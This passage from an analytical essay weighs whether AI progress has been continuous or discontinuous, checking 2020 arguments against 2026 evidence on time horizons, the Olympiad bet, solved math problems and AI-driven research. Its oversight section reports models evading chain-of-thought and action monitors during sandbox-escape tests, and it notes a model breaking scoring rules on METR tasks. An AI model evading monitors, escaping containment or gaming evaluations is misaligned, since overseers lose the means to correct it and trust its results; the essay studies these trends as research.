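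On the first claim, Ngo thought that culture might be of little use to an animal until it can copy skills accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average. At 95% it passes through about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how far a skill spreads. In that case a jump could occur even under steady selection. Ngo gave this explanation a 40% probability. He gave 45% to an explanation that favours Christiano, in which evolution missed something useful. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so it is hard to select for in individuals. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture depends on complicated mental skills that had to evolve earlier. A commenter objected to the copying argument because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill might begin to spread suddenly, but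 the number of skills that spread could still rise smoothly.

Ngo's doubts about the second claim seem more serious. Researchers can overlook good ideas for years, as they did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Computers keep improving in the meantime, so an idea that would have given a modest gain early on may give a much larger one later. Researchers may also have trouble specifying what they want a system to learn, so they might train it on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. This approach is a lot like evolution.

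Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, disagreed. He read the reply as requiring only that people keep judging AI by its usefulness, not that they be clever. He compared evolution to a physics student who learns abstract algebra when physics requires it. Because the student was aiming at physics all along, only their algebra improves in a jump. Ngo said he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because each further layer of argument made him less sure that they were still discussing the right thing.

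Yudkowsky's 2021 version of the evolution argument doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Evolution can add only a modest number of genes in a few million years, yet the brains it produced for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans can also design nuclear plants. He concluded that some fairly small change must open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across it too. He accepted that progress in generality should look somewhat different when people aim for it, and that the usual method of training neural networks follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. Christiano's reply is still a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the human pattern, but it doesn't rule out a change of the kind Yudkowsky described.

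Christiano had also seen evolution as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. Evolution works in small steps, so it wouldn't have produced intelligence if that had required many parts that were useless until they came together. Martin called this a weak reason. It shows that a gradual path exists, but researchers may find an easier one, and Christiano's other argument implies that they won't follow evolution's route.

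### A threshold for generality

Rob Bensinger of MIRI traced the disagreement to different ideas of what AGI will be like. In what he called an unfair caricature, two people in the early twentieth century who don't yet understand nuclear physics argue about how powerful an atomic bomb would be. One pictures better TNT and the other a small Sun, so they disagree about how large the improvement would be.

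To make the question more concrete, Martin took a list of missing abilities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*:

- understanding language as people do
- learning cumulatively
- discovering new kinds of action
- managing one's own mental activity

He then imagined an AI that is good at everything on the list except managing its mental activity. Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with an AI that has all four abilities, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable. How much the weakness matters depends on how the abilities combine. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the weak ability scores 0.2 and the other three score 1. If overall capability is the average of the scores, the AI is at 80% of the full level, and fixing the weakness raises its capability by a quarter. If capability is the product, the AI is at 20%, and fixing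 the weakness makes it five times as capable.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates the number of breakthroughs still needed from the possibility of "missing gears". A jump could come because only a few large steps remain, or because the last of many small ones makes the rest work, so a longer list of needed breakthroughs wouldn't settle whether there will be a jump. Its example of missing gears is copying a human brain into a computer, where 99% of the work presumably doesn't produce anything like 99% of the abilities.

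Martin's intuition was that an AI lacking one of Russell's abilities would fall somewhere between the systems of 2020 and very advanced AI. He didn't know how seriously to take it and left the question for another post. In his summary, he still listed the lack of clear reasons to expect a threshold as one of three claims supporting continuity. AI Impacts was similarly cautious and called the arguments for treating AGI as a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

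Failing to find a reason to expect a threshold is strong evidence against one only if people would probably have found a reason if a threshold existed. Suppose someone is initially 20% confident that a threshold exists. If researchers in 2020 had a 50% chance of recognising a real one, their failure to do so should lower that confidence to 11%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should fall to about 18%. The second case seems closer to the truth because nobody knew how AGI would work, much as a chemist in 1900 had no clear reason to expect a critical mass.

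A low estimate therefore has to come mainly from the record of other technologies, which Bensinger and Shah debated in a 2021 discussion published by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Shah supposed that one technology in twenty had made a sudden, large impact, so he started from 5% for AI. He would raise the figure if AGI worked in a fundamentally different way from existing neural networks, just as nuclear bombs work differently from chemical ones, but he wasn't convinced that it would. Bensinger thought such base rates become weak evidence once we know that the invention resembles a human mind, which has already taken over the world once. He compared using them to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

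In his comparison, Bensinger assumes some of what he needs to show. Human history shows that general intelligence can be very powerful, but not whether AI systems slightly less general than people would be nearly as powerful. The problem with Shah's 5% is that it depends on which technologies one counts as similar.

Christiano argued that if generality is so useful, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general systems would be weaker than people. But their developers could then give them a hundred times more computing power, and the systems might already write code or do arithmetic far better than early humans could. Even if AI became general early, while still weak, it might not stay weak for the several years Christiano's forecast requires.

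## What has happened since 2020, set against the post's claims

Steady progress up to 2026 can't refute Yudkowsky's view, because the jump he expected could still come. But the two curves on Martin's graph in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also differ before AI reaches human level, and people can already check that part of the curves against actual progress.

### Capability trends

If Martin is right, measures of AI ability should already be rising faster than they were in 2020, without a sudden break. In Bostrom's scenario, the trend should look ordinary for now.

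The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model would succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
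|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest figure, November 2026 | 110 days | 10 times |

The first three doubling times come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. Developers did the larger runs, but no very large jump followed.

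The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is fast progress, but within the range one forecaster thought possible. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recalls guessing in January that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

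The slope of this trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it, which makes jumps hard to detect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data were therefore consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold jump. David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was, according to Understanding AI.

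Cheating makes this worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that broke the rules counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. At the latest doubling time, that gap equals about sixteen months of progress.

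The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A steadily improving AI would therefore cross that range quickly, and its progress would seem to speed up temporarily. The best models crossed most of the range in 2023 and 2024, so this might explain some of the speed-up then, but not the fast growth since.

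### Is a steeper slope a discontinuity?

Martin counted a step in the growth rate as a discontinuity, so it matters whether the speed-up was abrupt. *METR Time Horizons* dates it to around the start of 2024, when task length went from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, also began gaining points about twice as fast in early 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, accounted for a sizeable part of computing spending. The November figure doesn't show that slowdown yet.

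The yearly figures in the table look more gradual. Fitting one straight line to the early data and another to the late data can easily make gradual acceleration look like a sudden change. Suppose the growth rate rises by 30% every year for six years. Its average over the last three years will be 2.2 times its average over the first three, and the two lines will meet at a sharp bend, even though the growth rate rose by the same percentage each year.

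The same question arose again about Anthropic, the developer of Claude. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR used the company's own version of Epoch's index, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

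Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That would be a jump in both the level and the rate of progress, and Martin's definition counts both as discontinuities.

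Either step would be small, though. Growing 1.9 times as fast for a year puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its old trend, and AI Impacts only recorded jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Martin gave no minimum size for a discontinuity. If any bend counts, AI has probably had one already, but not one that anybody was arguing about in 2020. A bend more like Bostrom's would raise the rate to a large multiple of the old one within one or two generations of models, and these figures show nothing like that.

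All of these measures favour work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work and that none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's.

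Models with this uneven ability resemble the AI Martin imagined, which is weak in just one of Russell's abilities. He guessed that such an AI would fall between the AI of 2020 and very advanced AI, and that fairly describes the models of late 2026. These models are evidence against the idea that a system with a part missing would be nearly useless. It is still unknown whether adding better judgment would bring a modest gain or a huge one, and that is the part of the threshold argument that matters most.

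### The Olympiad bet

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that could be decided before the end of the world, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano expected AI to follow trends people could extrapolate, so he gave it less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025. Yudkowsky thought such trends were a poor guide and gave it more than 16%.

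In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. This is real but small support for his view, as neither man thought the result likely. When Christiano wrote up their bet, he said that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

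In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they had needed up to three days for some of the problems. Scoring seven more points within the contest's time limits a year later was quick progress from a nearby starting point rather than a jump. In both years the systems left problems unsolved, and in 2025 they failed on the hardest, which Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving. He was wrong about how soon gold would come, mostly because he underestimated how steep the trend was. That error counts against his forecasting more than against continuity. But Martin had said that discontinuity makes most sense as an idea about predictions, so a trend that surprises the person extrapolating it can't be dismissed entirely as evidence of discontinuity.

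### The open problems of 2026

The next surprise in mathematics was far larger. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

By AI Impacts' method, this is a jump of more than 33 years, because half a year produced as many solutions as over 34 years would have at the old rate. Someone who expected a generality threshold would have predicted something like this, while believers in continuity should have predicted a rising number of lesser results first, and then perhaps a flood.

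Steady improvement in AI can produce a sudden flood of solutions because a problem is either solved or not. People have already tried and failed to solve the open problems, so the famous ones tend to be slightly too hard for the best mathematicians, and few are easy. Suppose the difficulty of 100 such problems follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and an AI solves every problem up to its own level, which rises by 5 points every six months.

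| AI's level | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems newly solved | 0 | 2 | 14 | 34 | 34 |

The AI improves by the same amount each time, yet it solves almost none of mathematicians' famous problems for years and then solves a third of them in six months. Long proofs make the jump more sudden. If a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 37% of the time.

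The amount of effort put into solving problems also changed. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them on one day in October. No group of mathematicians has ever worked through a list like that. A model capable of these results might have existed for some time before anyone tried it on such a list, so the announcement date is weak evidence of when the ability appeared.

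A count of solved problems by date can't separate these explanations from a real jump in ability. To tell them apart, researchers could give several generations of models the same problems with the same computing budget. Success rates of 1%, 3% and 9% would mean the increase in solved problems came from steady improvement, while rates of 0%, 0% and 9% would look much more like a threshold. There is also some indirect evidence. Task lengths and benchmark scores grew quickly in 2026 but didn't leap as the count did, which makes a sudden general gain less likely, although there could have been one specific to mathematics.

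djbinder did test one idea that would have made the wave less impressive, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The distinction may not matter much to mathematicians. Yudkowsky said that smooth technological progress can have abrupt effects, and a jump in the number of solved problems is one such effect. AI can therefore overturn a field in six months while progress remains continuous in Martin's sense.

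### AI's part in AI research

Martin's red curve requires AI's help with research to grow continuously from slight to overwhelming, and progress to speed up as it does. If self-improvement has a threshold instead, AI might do more and more of the research with little effect on the pace of progress, until the pace suddenly changed.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures how much of the work Claude led under human supervision, not how much faster the work went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out. A share like this can rise this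 steeply for the same reason as the count of solved problems, when many tasks of similar difficulty come within reach together.

The amount of code has grown much more than the rate of progress. Anthropic reports that code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026, reaching eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

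METR's estimate is more relevant to Martin's argument because it concerns how fast the models themselves are improving. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, and thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A small trial also suggests that AI is speeding up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. They were 1.8 times as fast, but the trial covered one task and the comparison group already had AI help.

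If METR is right, one company has now roughly reached the starting point of Martin's gradual run, about six years after he wrote down the equation.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

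Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the October report was about the rate of progress and Kavukcuoglu was talking about its causes. AI could be contributing a lot while progress stays at its old pace because research is getting harder. But the two statements are still in tension, and the October report at least was based on measurements.

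So there is good evidence that AI is doing much more of the research, and moderate evidence, from one company, that this is speeding the research up. That is closer to Martin's red curve than to Bostrom's black one. There was also some warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

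### Oversight and the race between companies

Martin concluded that a large jump in capability would defeat iterated oversight, in which trusted AI systems help people supervise slightly stronger ones, because the system after the jump would be too much stronger than the one before it. Developers would then have to correctly specify what they want an AI to value on the first try. If progress were continuous, weaker systems could keep supervising stronger ones even through a very fast takeoff. We would therefore expect oversight to fail suddenly if Yudkowsky is right, and to have a chance of keeping up if Martin is.

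The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that oversight is getting weaker. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that many monitors read. They are also better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models in tests to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

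None of this required discontinuous progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Ordinary progress in a model's general abilities thus seems to weaken one of the main ways of monitoring it.

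This doesn't contradict Martin, who said only that iterated oversight could work without a jump, and the institute didn't test the full method he had in mind. But each supervisor in the chain has to catch most of what the next model does, and small losses compound. If each generation kept 95% of the previous one's reliability, about 60% would be left after ten.

In his Alignment Newsletter summary of Martin's post, Rohin Shah agreed that the dispute was mainly about the path to powerful AI, but thought the path was important in itself and had many ramifications. The reader who put continuity ahead of elapsed time argued that jumps determine which research agendas can work. Jumps may rule some agendas out, but the institute's findings suggest that the absence of a jump isn't enough to make the others work, and that researchers also need enough time between generations to repair failing methods.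 On this point, Martin's emphasis on calendar time looks better supported than it did in 2020.

His second conclusion was that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take control of the world, without a discontinuity. He quoted a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet" and keep their innovations to themselves while still benefiting from everyone else's. The first project's lead shrinks from a year to six months, but by then six months is equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution.

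Parts of this scenario resemble the present. Companies have stronger models in-house than they sell, and Anthropic described its cuts to METR's report as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But no company has the lead that the scenario requires. The top two models on Epoch's index in November came from different companies, and at the pace METR estimated, a six-month lead would equal about a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. For the scenario to work, each month of lead would have to represent many times more progress than under METR's estimate, while the gap between companies stayed about as long as it is now.
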